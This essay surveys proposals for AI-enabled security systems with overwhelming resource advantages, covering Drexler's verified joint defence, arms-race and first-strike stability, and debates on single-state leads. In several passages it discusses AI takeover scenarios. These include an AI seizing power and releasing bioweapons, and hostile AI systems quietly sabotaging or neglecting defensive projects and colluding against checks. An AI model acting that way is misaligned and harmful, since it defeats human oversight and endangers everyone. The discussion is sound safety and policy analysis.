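# AI-enabled security systems with large resource advantages: the case for them, and the risks to stability

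## What a large advantage in security resources means

An AI-enabled security system uses artificial intelligence to find threats, plan a response and carry it out. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, Eric Drexler proposed that defenders could prepare such systems early and equip them far better than any attacker. The attackers he had in mind were hostile AI systems, but he later extended the idea to rival great powers. Whether such a large advantage would make the world safer depends a good deal on which of these opponents the defender faces and which resources it has more of.

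An attacker might have ten drones, two scouting cameras and one planner. The defender has a hundred times as much of each, with a thousand interceptors, two hundred cameras and a hundred analysts, but it also has a hundred sites to protect. If it spreads its interceptors evenly, each site gets ten. The attacker can send all ten drones to one site, and the two sides are then evenly matched for the length of that attack. The defender does much better if its cameras detect the preparations and its analysts work out the target, because it can then move several hundred interceptors there in time.

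A defender's resource advantage is the ratio of its total computing, sensors, production and means of response to the attacker's. The ratio doesn't measure how much of that total the defender can use against a particular attack, and much of AI's potential benefit is in increasing that amount.

### Intelligence, analysis and effectors

A security system has three parts: intelligence, analysis and planning, and effectors. The British armed forces use a similar division for a network they are now building, the digital targeting web. According to POST, the UK Parliament's office of science and technology, sensors detect threats, "deciders" interpret the information and choose a response, and effectors carry it out. An effector can be an interceptor, a drone, a software patch or a police unit. In one of POST's hypothetical examples, a warship detects drones heading for an island base and destroys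 some of them. The ship sends its data to a headquarters, where officers confirm the threat and order a jet to shoot down the rest, while the base readies its own air defences.

Better analysis can raise the value of a defender's existing sensors and effectors. In the Second World War, British air defence used radar together with the "Tizzy angle", a simple rule for plotting a fighter's course towards a bomber. In *From Data to Victory*, Grossman and Goldman (2026) credit the rule with raising the interception rate to about 90 per cent when the bomber's altitude was known.

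In intelligence, the main gain so far is speed. Grossman and Goldman describe a system that the US National Security Agency deployed in Iraq in 2007 against roadside bombs. It combined intercepted signals with satellite images, material from raids and reports from the ground. Processing them there cut the time information took to reach soldiers from days or weeks to hours or even minutes. More capable models might also uncover what an opponent is trying to hide. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI could infer protected facts from unprotected ones, without a spy or a leak. They treat this as an open question, and add that a rival may be unable to observe discoveries made inside a small data centre.

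Pruet and colleagues describe planning in terms of depth, meaning how many decisions ahead a planner can reliably follow the consequences. Some moves look attractive for several steps and turn out badly only later. If the harm from a move appears only at the eighth step, a planner who can see six steps ahead will miss it, while one who can see nine will avoid the move. A small improvement that takes one side past the eighth step therefore changes the contest abruptly, while a larger one that stops at seven changes very little.

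AI gives effectors, such as drones, some independence from their operators. Grossman and Goldman report that Ukrainian drone pilots hand control to an image model before the drone enters the range of Russian jamming, and the model steers it to the target without a radio link. AI can also help to assign effectors to targets. Ukraine's digital ministry says that DELTA, its battlefield network, supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025, though this is a wartime government's account of its own system. Britain is pursuing the same idea, with £740 million planned up to 2029/30 for connecting sensors, deciders and effectors, according to the defence publisher Janes.

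### Three sources of advantage

A defender can start earlier, have more computing and production, or have access to systems that the attacker lacks.

An early start is central to Drexler's proposal. He borrows the term "superpower" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it for a capability that substantially exceeds that of the rest of the world combined, so only one agent can have it at a time. Drexler points out that a newly built system might perform at a superintelligent level, meaning far better than any human at its tasks, and still have no superpower if defenders already run services of the same standard. He applies "superintelligent" to services and does not assume a single machine with goals of its own. The argument works best when nobody can oppose the defenders' preparation.

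Computing and production are easier to count, but how much advantage they give is uncertain. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI computing would make discoveries at a decisively faster pace, and do not claim to know. The gain may be modest if capabilities improve gradually with resources, but a small lead could matter enormously if they jump at certain thresholds. The computing also has to be available at the right moment, and they suggest measuring the delay between a government's decision to use it for a national purpose and its coming online. Grossman and Goldman emphasize deployment, arguing that a good enough model in working use is more useful than a better one still in the laboratory.

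An advantage based on exclusive access to a technology tends to be temporary. It lasts only while the holder keeps developing better technology or keeps what it has secret. In 2003 Google unveiled a file system that let it analyse data on a scale its competitors could not match, and it built further tools on top. Competitors had nothing comparable until an open-source version, Hadoop, appeared. Grossman and Goldman note that Google had moved on to the next generation by then.

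### Small actors and rival states

Against a terrorist group, a criminal gang or a rogue AI system that has escaped its operators' control, a hundredfold margin is plausible. A state has a tax base, factories, laws and police, and such an opponent usually has to hide. Deterrence is also a weaker fallback if defence fails. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post about deterrence among states developing superintelligence, argues that powerful nations can deter each other in various ways, while non-state actors offer no such assurance. The margin is not guaranteed, though. Pruet and colleagues warn that if dangerous capabilities become cheap to acquire, small groups could develop destabilising weapons, and a rogue system that gained control of large data centres would no longer be a small opponent.

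A rival state can respond by building its own sensors and interceptors, buying more missiles or attacking the defender's computers, and it can watch the defender's preparations from the beginning. Very large margins between great powers are also hard to find. Pruet and colleagues cite American spending on defence research and development, which was about $78.1 billion in 2016, over seven times as much as all the other OECD countries combined. That ratio is still far below a hundred. Most of those countries are also American allies, and neither China nor Russia belongs to the OECD.

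### The security dilemma and the offence-defence balance

The steps that one state takes for its own safety often make other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts this with household precautions such as window bars, which alarm only burglars. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would allow Germany's army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position only half correct, because the Royal Navy could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

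A defender with overwhelming resources is an extreme case of the security dilemma. Jervis observes that when a state becomes invulnerable by being stronger than most others, they have little leverage over its behaviour, so they grow apprehensive and arm. The state's good intentions are not enough to reassure them, because no government can bind its successors. Against a gang or a rogue AI system, the defender is much more like a householder securing a home, although neighbouring states may still wonder what else its equipment can do.

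How sharp the dilemma is depends partly on the offence-defence balance: how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, at given levels of spending on each side. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, put this into a formula. Write A for the attacker's investment, D for the defender's, and F(A, D) for the success that the attacker can expect. One of their measures fixes the ratio R of the defender's investment to the attacker's and asks how well the attacker does:

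F(D/R, D)

With R = 100, this describes the drone case. The answer can change as D grows, even if the ratio stays the same. For example, a wall along a whole border is far more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can go round the half wall. In their models of ground invasions and of attacks on undiscovered software flaws, growth on both sides helps the attacker at low levels of investment and the defender at high ones. A hundredfold margin over a small attacker may therefore be more or less useful than the same margin over a large one.

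The balance between attack and defence also varies within a single field. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviewed nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and found no single answer to which side AI would help.

A resource advantage is one party's lead in what it holds, which is separate from the offence-defence balance, or how far weapons and terrain favour attack or defence at given levels of spending. A rich defender may therefore hold out even where attack is easier. It may also frighten its neighbours where defence is easier. Jervis's most hopeful conclusions about strong defences don't rule this out, because they assume states of roughly equal size.

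### Stability, retaliation and escalation

Arms-race stability means that one side's purchases do not set off an endless series of replies. Jervis explains how a strong defence produces it. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a state can offset each new unit of its rival's arms with half a unit of its own. If one side adds 100 units, the other answers with 50, the first replies with 25, and the additions shrink towards a combined total of 200. If it takes two units to offset one, the replies grow to 200, 400 and 800, and continue until a side runs out of money.

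First-strike stability is the absence of an incentive to attack first in a crisis. Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish it from the balance of investments, because a country that can defend itself cheaply over the years might still gain by attacking first on a given day. Europe's armies had this incentive in the summer of 1914. They believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other side's mobilisation, so they rushed to move first. The navies knew that mines, submarines and coastal fortifications made an early attack hopeless, and Jervis notes that they prepared to defend.

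Among nuclear powers this stability rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Jervis therefore classes missiles on submarines as defensive, because they can punish an attack but are poorly suited to counterforce, meaning attacks on an opponent's weapons and command, especially its nuclear forces. He classes the defence of cities as mainly offensive, because a state whose people are safe from retaliation is free to threaten others. So very good city defences, or very good sensors for tracking submarines, could look to a nuclear rival like preparation for a first strike. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040, before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had first deployed, that would amount to a century of research at the old pace.

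Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, such as from sabotage to open fighting or from conventional to nuclear weapons. Leaders may escalate deliberately, or by accident because of a false alarm or a misread signal. Having time to check warnings helps prevent such accidents. Faster analysis can give leaders more of that time, but it can also shorten the time each side believes it has.

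### Jervis's four cases

Jervis combines the offence-defence balance with another question: can an observer tell a posture meant for defence from one meant for attack?

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous. States can protect themselves only by menacing others, and attack is the best protection. Europe before 1914 comes close. | The dilemma remains but is milder. New arms add more to their owner's safety than they take from others. Most periods of history fit best here. |
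| **Postures look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can buy different weapons from aggressors, whose purchases give warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves. |

Leaders' beliefs about military technology matter here as much as the technology itself. Jervis thinks Europe could have been in the doubly stable case in the first decade of the twentieth century if its leaders had understood what trenches and machine guns would do. Instead, they expected short, decisive wars and acted on that belief.

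Drexler's goal of "defensive stability", in which each side can block attack and none can usefully strike first, belongs in the same corner of the table. Large resources might help with blocking attacks, but they do less to show others that a posture is defensive, particularly in intelligence and planning. In another of POST's examples, a radar detects a suspected enemy tank, a drone confirms its position and software matches it to the best weapon nearby. This system works equally well whichever side of the border the tank is on. Fixed interceptors and software patches are easier to recognise as defensive, so how easily others can tell defence from offence may vary between parts of a security system.

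There are roughly four views on such an advantage. Drexler proposes that rivals build defensive systems together and verify them, and in his later series *Rethinking Our Options* he expects better verification to make new security arrangements possible. Others doubt that rivals will cooperate in time, and want one state or alliance to hold the lead and use it to keep the peace. Some think the lead itself is dangerous, because rivals have reason to attack early if they fear that the leader will gain a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to impose its will on everyone else. Sceptics expect opponents to cancel out the advantage by hiding, deceiving and adapting.

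## The case for overwhelming defence, prepared early and verified

Bostrom's examples of superpowers include strategic planning, software hacking, social manipulation and economic production. In his 2019 report, Drexler contrasts superpowers with "supercapabilities", which are enormous by present standards but which many agents can have at once. An AI system that finds software flaws a thousand times faster than the best engineers has a supercapability, but it has little power over software that others have already repaired with comparable systems.

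Drexler accepts that a superpower could arise if a project used AI to speed up its own AI research, pulled far ahead of its nearest competitor and gained a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks supercapabilities will follow from superintelligence in any case, but that people can influence whether such a gap opens. He points out that some operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of their security, which would leave even a brilliant hacker with nothing to exploit. The proofs cover only certain properties, however, and a hacker can still trick users.

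### The four steps

Drexler's plan assumes that defenders can use superintelligent-level services before anyone faces an equally capable hostile system. In his 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, he chose military planning as a hard example of such a service. A planning system would show commanders several options, each with different trade-offs between civilian deaths, international opinion and the effect on enemy forces. The commanders would choose, and strategy moves slowly enough to give them time.

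The work starts with contests between AI systems that design attacks and AI systems that design defences. Drexler would give the simulated attackers better technology than a real attacker is likely to have, because nobody can know in advance how good a future attacker's weapons will be. He would also give the defenders as large an advantage in numbers as they need. Defenders can decide how many interceptors or sensors to build, and Drexler expects advanced AI to make enormous quantities affordable. A defence that wins under these conditions should have a wide margin against a real attacker with poorer weapons.

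Suppose a simulated drone dodges nine interceptors out of ten. Ten interceptors leave it a 35 per cent chance of getting through, fifty leave it about half of one per cent, and a hundred leave it fewer than three chances in 100,000. But this assumes that the interceptors' chances are independent. If the drone carries a decoy that fools every interceptor of that type, a hundred do no better than one. Large numbers can make up for weak equipment, but they don't help much against an attack that nobody thought of. Drexler therefore wants the contests to explore, at least as designs, nearly everything that is physically possible to build.

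The defenders then deploy the winning designs before any attacker is ready, with more computing and equipment than the contests suggested they would need.

The defenders also have to keep watch. In Drexler's plan, they monitor physical capability to get a reliable upper limit on what an opponent could do, so they don't have to know its intentions or read its code. If they know that a suspect group has electricity and materials for at most 200 drones, they can prepare for 200, whatever the group is planning. If they can only rule out more than 5,000, they have to prepare for 25 times as many.

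Finally, the defenders use their resources to stop the threats they find. Crude security systems would rely on forceful intervention or tight limits on what anyone may own, but Drexler hopes that better-designed ones could use milder measures. Such a system could easily become a police state, a danger he acknowledges in his later essays.

If the plan worked, people could live alongside AI systems that don't share their values, because those systems would lack the physical means to do great harm. Drexler prefers this to the idea of one benevolent AI governing the world. He thinks human values can't be defined in a way that people would generally accept, and he expects powerful states to oppose any project that tried to take control.

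### From rogue systems to great powers

A rogue AI system may start small, but a rival state can have as many factories as the defender. Drexler's *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024) nevertheless proposes that great powers deploy defensive systems together, on a very large scale and with verification. The proposal relies on what he calls implementation capacity, the ability to design, produce and deploy complex systems quickly and in bulk, which he expects AI to expand enormously.

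In a footnote he calls the phrase "defense-dominant technologies" misleading, because it assumes that the two sides deploy on similar scales. He expects very unequal deployments to become feasible. If stopping one missile takes three interceptors, the attacker wins when the two sides have equal numbers, and an analyst would say the technology favours offence. But a defender with a hundred interceptors for every missile is still safe.

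Two powers with equal resources can each have far more defensive equipment than the other has offensive equipment, if they agree on what to build. If each produces 1,000 units of arms, with 990 for defence and 10 for attack, each has 99 defensive units for every unit that could attack it. If one power then secretly shifts half of its production to attack, its rival's margin falls to about 2 to 1, which is too little when stopping a missile takes three interceptors. The overwhelming margin therefore depends on both sides keeping the agreement.

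This is why Drexler pairs the deployments with verification through structured transparency, meaning arrangements that reveal agreed facts while keeping other information secret. He argues that if each side could tell the other's defensive forces from offensive ones, the powers would move from the most dangerous of Jervis's cases towards the doubly stable one.

Drexler doesn't expect governments to change course soon. In his scenario, they keep competing while analysts in rival countries prepare plans for joint defence, partly through unofficial talks. Growing uncertainty eventually undermines the old consensus, and both powers can then use the plans to switch to defensive production within years, or possibly months. Arms manufacturers and military research institutes would have a reason to support the change, because they would design and build the new systems.

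The case rests on a sweeping technical claim, which Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* (2025) offers as a truism: "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything." His example is an engineered pandemic. Even if nobody could stop one after its release, AI systems could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and prevent anyone from making the organism. But the condition "properly positioned" makes the claim impossible to disprove, because any failure could be blamed on poor positioning. Positioning the resources properly also requires a kind of access that rival states normally refuse.

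### The payoff matrix

In the same essay, Drexler uses stylised numbers to set out the incentives of two great powers, each of which can either seek joint defence or try to dominate the other.

| | **The rival seeks joint defence** | **The rival seeks domination** |
|---|---|---|
| **The state seeks joint defence** | 95 for each | −100 for the state, +100 for the rival |
| **The state seeks domination** | +100 for the state, −100 for the rival | ±100? for each |

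The question mark is Drexler's, and it stands for the deep uncertainty of an arms race. If p is a state's chance of winning that race, its expected payoff is

100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

Joint defence gives a state 95, so racing is better only if p, its chance of winning, is above 97.5 per cent. At even odds, racing is worth nothing to it. At most one of the two states can have a chance that high, though both may believe they do.

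Drexler's *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025) argues that this confidence is unattainable. New algorithms can overturn forecasts based on computing power, new weapons often perform unexpectedly in war, and neither side knows what the other has stolen or developed in secret. He cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had been inside American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023. Confidence would also be dangerous, since a state that expected to lose might attack first.

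The 97.5 per cent threshold depends heavily on the value of joint defence. If it were worth 60 instead of 95, a state would need only an 80 per cent chance of winning to prefer the race. Drexler chose a high number because he expects AI to make everyone much richer. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his summary of the series, he imagines resources growing a thousandfold and assumes that the benefit of wealth rises with its logarithm. A state that now has half of everything would multiply its wealth by 1,000 if it kept that share and by 1,800 if it seized 90 per cent. In base-10 logarithms, those gains are 3 and about 3.26, so conquest adds less than a tenth to the benefit. But the calculation covers only material welfare, and Drexler admits that it may undervalue the joy of crushing an adversary or winning back sacred soil.

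The matrix itself has a more serious problem. The 97.5 per cent figure compares joint defence with a race that both states have entered. If a state expects its rival to stay defensive, it can get 100 by seeking domination and only 95 by cooperating. If it expects the rival to seek domination, cooperating brings −100, and racing is better if it has any chance of winning. The matrix is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by seeking domination whatever the other does, and both usually end up worse off than under joint defence.

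Drexler argues that governments don't consider joint defence largely because they assume it is technically impossible. In his view, they would choose it if they had mutual confidence and decided rationally, with good information. By his numbers, mutual confidence matters most, because a state that knows joint defence is feasible still gains by cheating.

Verification can change this. Suppose that inspectors have a chance q of catching a bid for domination early enough to turn it back into an even race, worth 0. Cheating on a faithful partner is then worth 100(1 − q), which is less than 95 once q is above 5 per cent. Fear of the other side is harder to remove. If a state thinks there is a chance c that its rival will cheat, joint defence is its better choice only when

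c < (100q − 5) / 95

If inspections catch half of all attempts to cheat, the state prefers joint defence to racing only when it puts the chance that its rival will cheat below about 47 per cent. If inspections catch nine in ten, that threshold rises to almost 90 per cent. Good verification therefore makes joint defence stable once both sides have adopted it, but a state that is certain its rival will cheat still prefers to race.

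Drexler would put pressure on a reluctant rival, drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings. A threat promises a punishment that may be too damaging to carry out, while a warning describes what will follow from the situation anyway, in this case an arms race that could destroy both countries. Drexler adds that if a rival understands joint defence and still refuses it, the refusal may be a sign of hostile intent. That inference is risky, since a government that doubts the inspectors might also refuse.

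### Can preparation be early and unopposed?

The 2019 argument requires defenders to prepare early and without opposition, and Drexler's later essays make both conditions harder to assume. In a footnote to *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he gives the order in which he expects the necessary capabilities to arrive. Provably secure software comes first, because AI is already advancing quickly in coding and theorem-proving. Structured transparency follows, since it depends on trustworthy software. Large productive capacity takes longer, because manufacturing systems are harder to develop than programs or sensors, and new equipment can't be deployed in bulk until that capacity exists. Overwhelming, verified defence comes last because it depends on all of these.

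By the time defenders can build a hundred interceptors for every attacking weapon, AI systems will have been designing software, factories and probably weapons for some time. A hostile system could appear at any point in that sequence. Drexler thinks faster progress would shorten the timetable without changing the order, so the problem would remain. The parts that could come early are planning, secure software and some of the sensors.

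Opposition is also more likely between states. Drexler argues that preparation need not provoke it, since governments already make contingency plans for transformative AI. This is plausible for studies and simulations, which cost little and can be copied by a rival, but much less so for mass production, which a rival can see and may fear. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his recent essays, notes that he says little about many important questions.

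Early preparation requires a gap between the arrival of AI systems that can do expert research and the wide use of powerful AI agents. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, writes that he expects no clear gap. He also uses MD5, a method for checking that data is genuine, to show how slowly people adopt better protection. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5 in 1996, practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems were still using it in 2020.

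### Relative power and the ratio of defenders to attackers

Barak nonetheless argues that humanity can survive a superintelligence with hostile aims, for much the same reason as Drexler. What matters is relative power. North Korea has an estimated fifty or more nuclear bombs. With that arsenal 200 years ago, it might have ruled the world, but today it is poor and isolated because other states have far more power.

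He simplifies intelligence to units of computing, which people can use for attack, defence or ordinary business. He thinks the present order can continue as long as defenders have much more computing than attackers. The safe ratio might change, because intelligence may multiply an attacker's strength more than a defender's, but the ratio shouldn't become infinite. Very large attacks may also be disproportionately hard, since killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones. To maintain the ratio, he would always reserve a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing for safety work, including monitoring.

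One commenter on Barak's post accepts that the ratio is finite but doubts that defenders can always reach it in time. Superintelligent systems might produce a century of technological progress in five years, including many new weapons, and defenders would have to cope with every one. If they had an independent 95 per cent chance of surviving each of ten such weapons, their chance of surviving all ten would be only about 60 per cent. The commenter gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth in 1825. Deflecting it would have been possible in principle, but no civilisation of the time could have done it.

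Barak answers that he is not promising survival. His claim applies when the defenders completely dominate their opponents, as the United States dominates North Korea, and not when the two are closer, as with the United States and Russia. This limit makes the claim more believable, but it leaves open how defenders would gain and keep such a lead.

### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has described in more detail what the defenders might build. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world, silently spreads biological weapons through major cities in 2030 and kills almost everyone. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects that the attacker's technology advances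 extremely fast while everyone else's defences barely change, even though medicine in the same scenario cures cancer and even ageing by 2029.

For biology, he suggests cleaner indoor air, sensors that tell people within hours that they are infected, and ways to strengthen the immune system. He guesses that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, rapid isolation by 3 and stronger immunity by 1.5. These multiply to 18, within his overall estimate of 10 to 20. He says a reduction of this size would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles, but the lower end of his range may not be enough. If each patient would otherwise infect 15 people, an eighteenfold cut brings that below one and ends the outbreak, while a tenfold cut leaves it at 1.5, so the disease keeps spreading. He doesn't expect a clean victory for the defenders, but a good chance that an attack would partly fail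 might still deter an AI that already holds a powerful position and has a lot to lose.

Buterin thinks cyber defence will eventually have the advantage, because developers with strong bug-finding tools can fix their code before releasing it. He concedes that most experts are less optimistic. To protect people from a highly persuasive AI, he would give them AIs that run on their own devices, serve their interests and point out manipulation. Getting everyone to use one quickly would be difficult, so he would settle at first for protecting politicians, officials and others who make the most important decisions.

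These defences work only if local authorities, rather than puppets of the hostile AI, still run physical security. The AI must also be unable to disable everyone's defences by hacking them all at once, and it must not control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare.

Buterin wants more "armor the sheep" and less "hunt down all the wolves" than Drexler does. Clean air and secure software protect people without anyone having to identify an attacker, while Drexler's plan also relies on watching untrustworthy actors and intervening against them. Buterin warns that a powerful AI could take over such centralised systems and use them for attack. He also thinks that defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of the others, so he wants AI capabilities to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power.

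### Will anyone build the defences in time?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence could defeat any particular method of attack, including biological weapons, but doubts that such a rival will exist. He expects power to be concentrated in very few hands by then, and fears that defenders could not overcome a six-month lead. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would need an AI that shares human aims, and he expects the extra work of building one to delay that company by more than three months.

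Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that a six-month lag seems manageable because an AI takeover would also need physical infrastructure that takes years to build. They disagree partly about whether an attacker needs factories. If it does, slow construction delays both sides and gives defenders time to see the danger. But slow construction mainly hurts the defenders if the attacker can act through existing institutions, as the AI in Kokotajlo's scenario does.

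The AI systems might also sabotage the defensive work. Another participant, Abram Demski, pointed out that the best defensive technology would come from AI systems, and in the scenario all the best systems belong to one coalition. They could fail to produce anything that might stop them. Kokotajlo added that a hostile AI could fund many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that matter. Davidson suggested a test in which the AI and human experts separately list the fifty most promising defences. A good idea that appeared only on the human list would be grounds for suspicion. Kokotajlo doubted that the company's staff would agree on what such an omission meant.

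Drexler would have many AI systems compete to propose plans and criticise each other's work, so that no single system is indispensable. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that these opposing roles make collusion difficult. The arrangement works best when the systems differ, but Demski worries that even hundreds of AI companies would use similar training methods and data. Davidson's test has a related weakness, because human experts can't notice that a defence is missing if none of them would have thought of it. Both checks would help more against moderately capable systems than against the superintelligence they are supposed to contain.

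Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, raised a more practical objection in the same discussion. He asked where, if defensive AI naturally stays ahead of harmful AI, is the AI that talks people out of psychosis brought on by AI, and why did nobody build it beforehand? He added that even Covid-19 hadn't led governments to end gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more transmissible or harmful, or to invest massively in defences against the next disaster.

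Barak draws nearly the opposite lesson from the pandemic, which he says showed that governments can mobilise quickly and impose harsh restrictions. Both observations can be true, because governments acted fast once the disease was spreading but did much less to prevent another outbreak. Defences against a superintelligent attack would have to be in place beforehand, so Yudkowsky's point is more relevant here. Two examples can't show that early preparation always fails, but Buterin agrees that many of his measures look unrealistic to deploy quickly in the present world. He replies that *AI 2027* doesn't describe the present world either, because its technology advances so quickly.

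Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a full scenario, including who builds the defensive tools and when. He predicted that nobody would have the technical ability to build them until 2028, when a hostile AI might already be undermining whoever tried. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out*, a project with input from Buterin, includes a defence-focused scenario that runs to 2035. The institute offers it as a starting point for criticism, not as a forecast.

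### Buying time

Buterin and Kokotajlo agree that defence becomes more feasible if superintelligence arrives later. Buterin says a ten-year wait is less risky than a three-year one. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since proposed such a delay in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the proposal would also spread power across more companies and countries, which is close to what Buterin considers necessary for defence.

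The two governments would place nearly all AI chips in data centres that both sides can inspect. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a commentary by a contributor to the scenario, reports an estimate that they could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. That would leave about 66 known chips for each hidden one, a large resource advantage over anyone who cheats. But the AI systems in the monitored centres would stay below an agreed capability limit, which a secret project could try to exceed. The defenders would have far more chips but might eventually face an opponent with better technology, the situation Drexler wants the design contests to simulate.

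The project's forecasters calculate that a country hiding 1.5 per cent of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The greater worry is that the agreement could collapse. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades before expiring in 2026, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran held for barely two years.

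## The case for a lead held by one state or alliance

Joint defence works only if rivals keep their agreement until the equipment is built. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects such agreements to fail. He wants the United States and its democratic allies to reach superintelligence first, keep a comfortable lead and use it to set the rules. He argued this in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, mainly in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*.

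Aschenbrenner objects that treaties are vulnerable to "breakout", a secret dash by one party to get ahead. Arms control in the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither would have gained much by secretly building a few hundred more. If both had gone down to zero, the same few hundred would have given the cheating side a monopoly. He thinks an agreement on superintelligence would be as fragile as a world without warheads, because a head start of a few months might be decisive. Drexler hopes that large stocks of defensive equipment would make cheating unrewarding again. Those stocks don't exist yet, and Aschenbrenner's objection is strongest until they do.

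### From faster research to accepted terms

Aschenbrenner argues that a country with superintelligence could run the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, and he expects them to make a century of military progress in less than ten years. Robot factories would then build what they designed, along with more robot factories, until the country had millions of interceptors and billions of drones.

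Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological gap can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers, although attackers normally want three to five times as many troops as dug-in defenders. The coalition still won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000, thanks to guided weapons, better sights and early stealth aircraft. Aschenbrenner puts the technological gap at 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce a similar gap.

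But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and a nuclear-armed rival could still threaten to retaliate. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would remove that threat too. Better sensors and analysis could find the quietest submarines and mobile launchers, and mouse-sized drones could sabotage weapons and command posts. The factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. He points to Iran's attack on Israel, in which defenders reportedly intercepted 99 per cent of about 300 missiles.

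A defence that lets three missiles through counts as a success if their warheads are conventional, but the standard for nuclear warheads is much higher. Suppose a rival has 300 nuclear warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95 per cent of them, leaving 15. Even if the attacker's defences have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, there is about a one-in-seven chance that at least one gets through. The attacker would also have to trust a system it had never tried against a real nuclear strike. A lead large enough to win a conventional war may therefore be too small to cancel a nuclear deterrent.

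Once an American victory looked certain, Aschenbrenner would have the United States offer China and other adversaries a deal. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, while they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of weapons. He models this on the nuclear non-proliferation system, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology and backed the rules with its military power. That history supports him only in part. Many states without bombs accepted such terms, but the Soviet Union used the years of American monopoly to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. He also accepts that a losing rival might attack the leading project before any deal. Other writers describe a deterrent based on that possibility, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage any bid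 for sole control of superintelligence.

### Amodei's coalition

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, puts more weight on making the lead attractive to others. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to a growing group of countries, until its opponents would do better to join than to compete. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark notes that Amodei and the RAND Corporation call this strategy the "entente". Tegmark considers it contrary to American security interests, whatever one's geopolitical preferences.

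Amodei described the plan in more detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He imagines a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each assigned to military strategy, drone production, weapons research and intelligence. He writes that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War. Coalition members would share chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to adversaries. They would also share intelligence and make sure they jointly produced enough drones, cyber defences and classified computing. Each would keep its sovereignty but would have to protect its own citizens from AI-powered repression. The coalition would start with close allies and admit any country that met its standards, ideally the whole world.

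An alliance has an advantage over a single state because no one country controls the supply of advanced chips. Anthropic's policy paper on the competition with China, *2028* (2026), lists essential companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The paper also describes a continuing contest, with no finish line after which one side has won. Aschenbrenner's deal, by contrast, depends on rivals concluding that they have lost for good.

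According to course material from Aalborg University, Aschenbrenner has since founded an AI-focused investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion. Dubach reviews his 2024 forecasts in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Commercial deals and looser export controls also differ from the tighter security that Aschenbrenner expected. This matters for his plan because a technical lead doesn't by itself produce a united alliance.

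### Policy in Washington and Beijing

American leaders have adopted much of this reasoning. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, cited in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). The government restricts sales of the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, a policy that Anthropic traces through the last three administrations. It also promotes exports of American AI and plans a national missile shield, Golden Dome. Some military writers go further. Zweibelson, in an article for the Marine Corps University Press, calls for a new philosophy of war so that the "Free World" can win the race to artificial general intelligence and survive the result.

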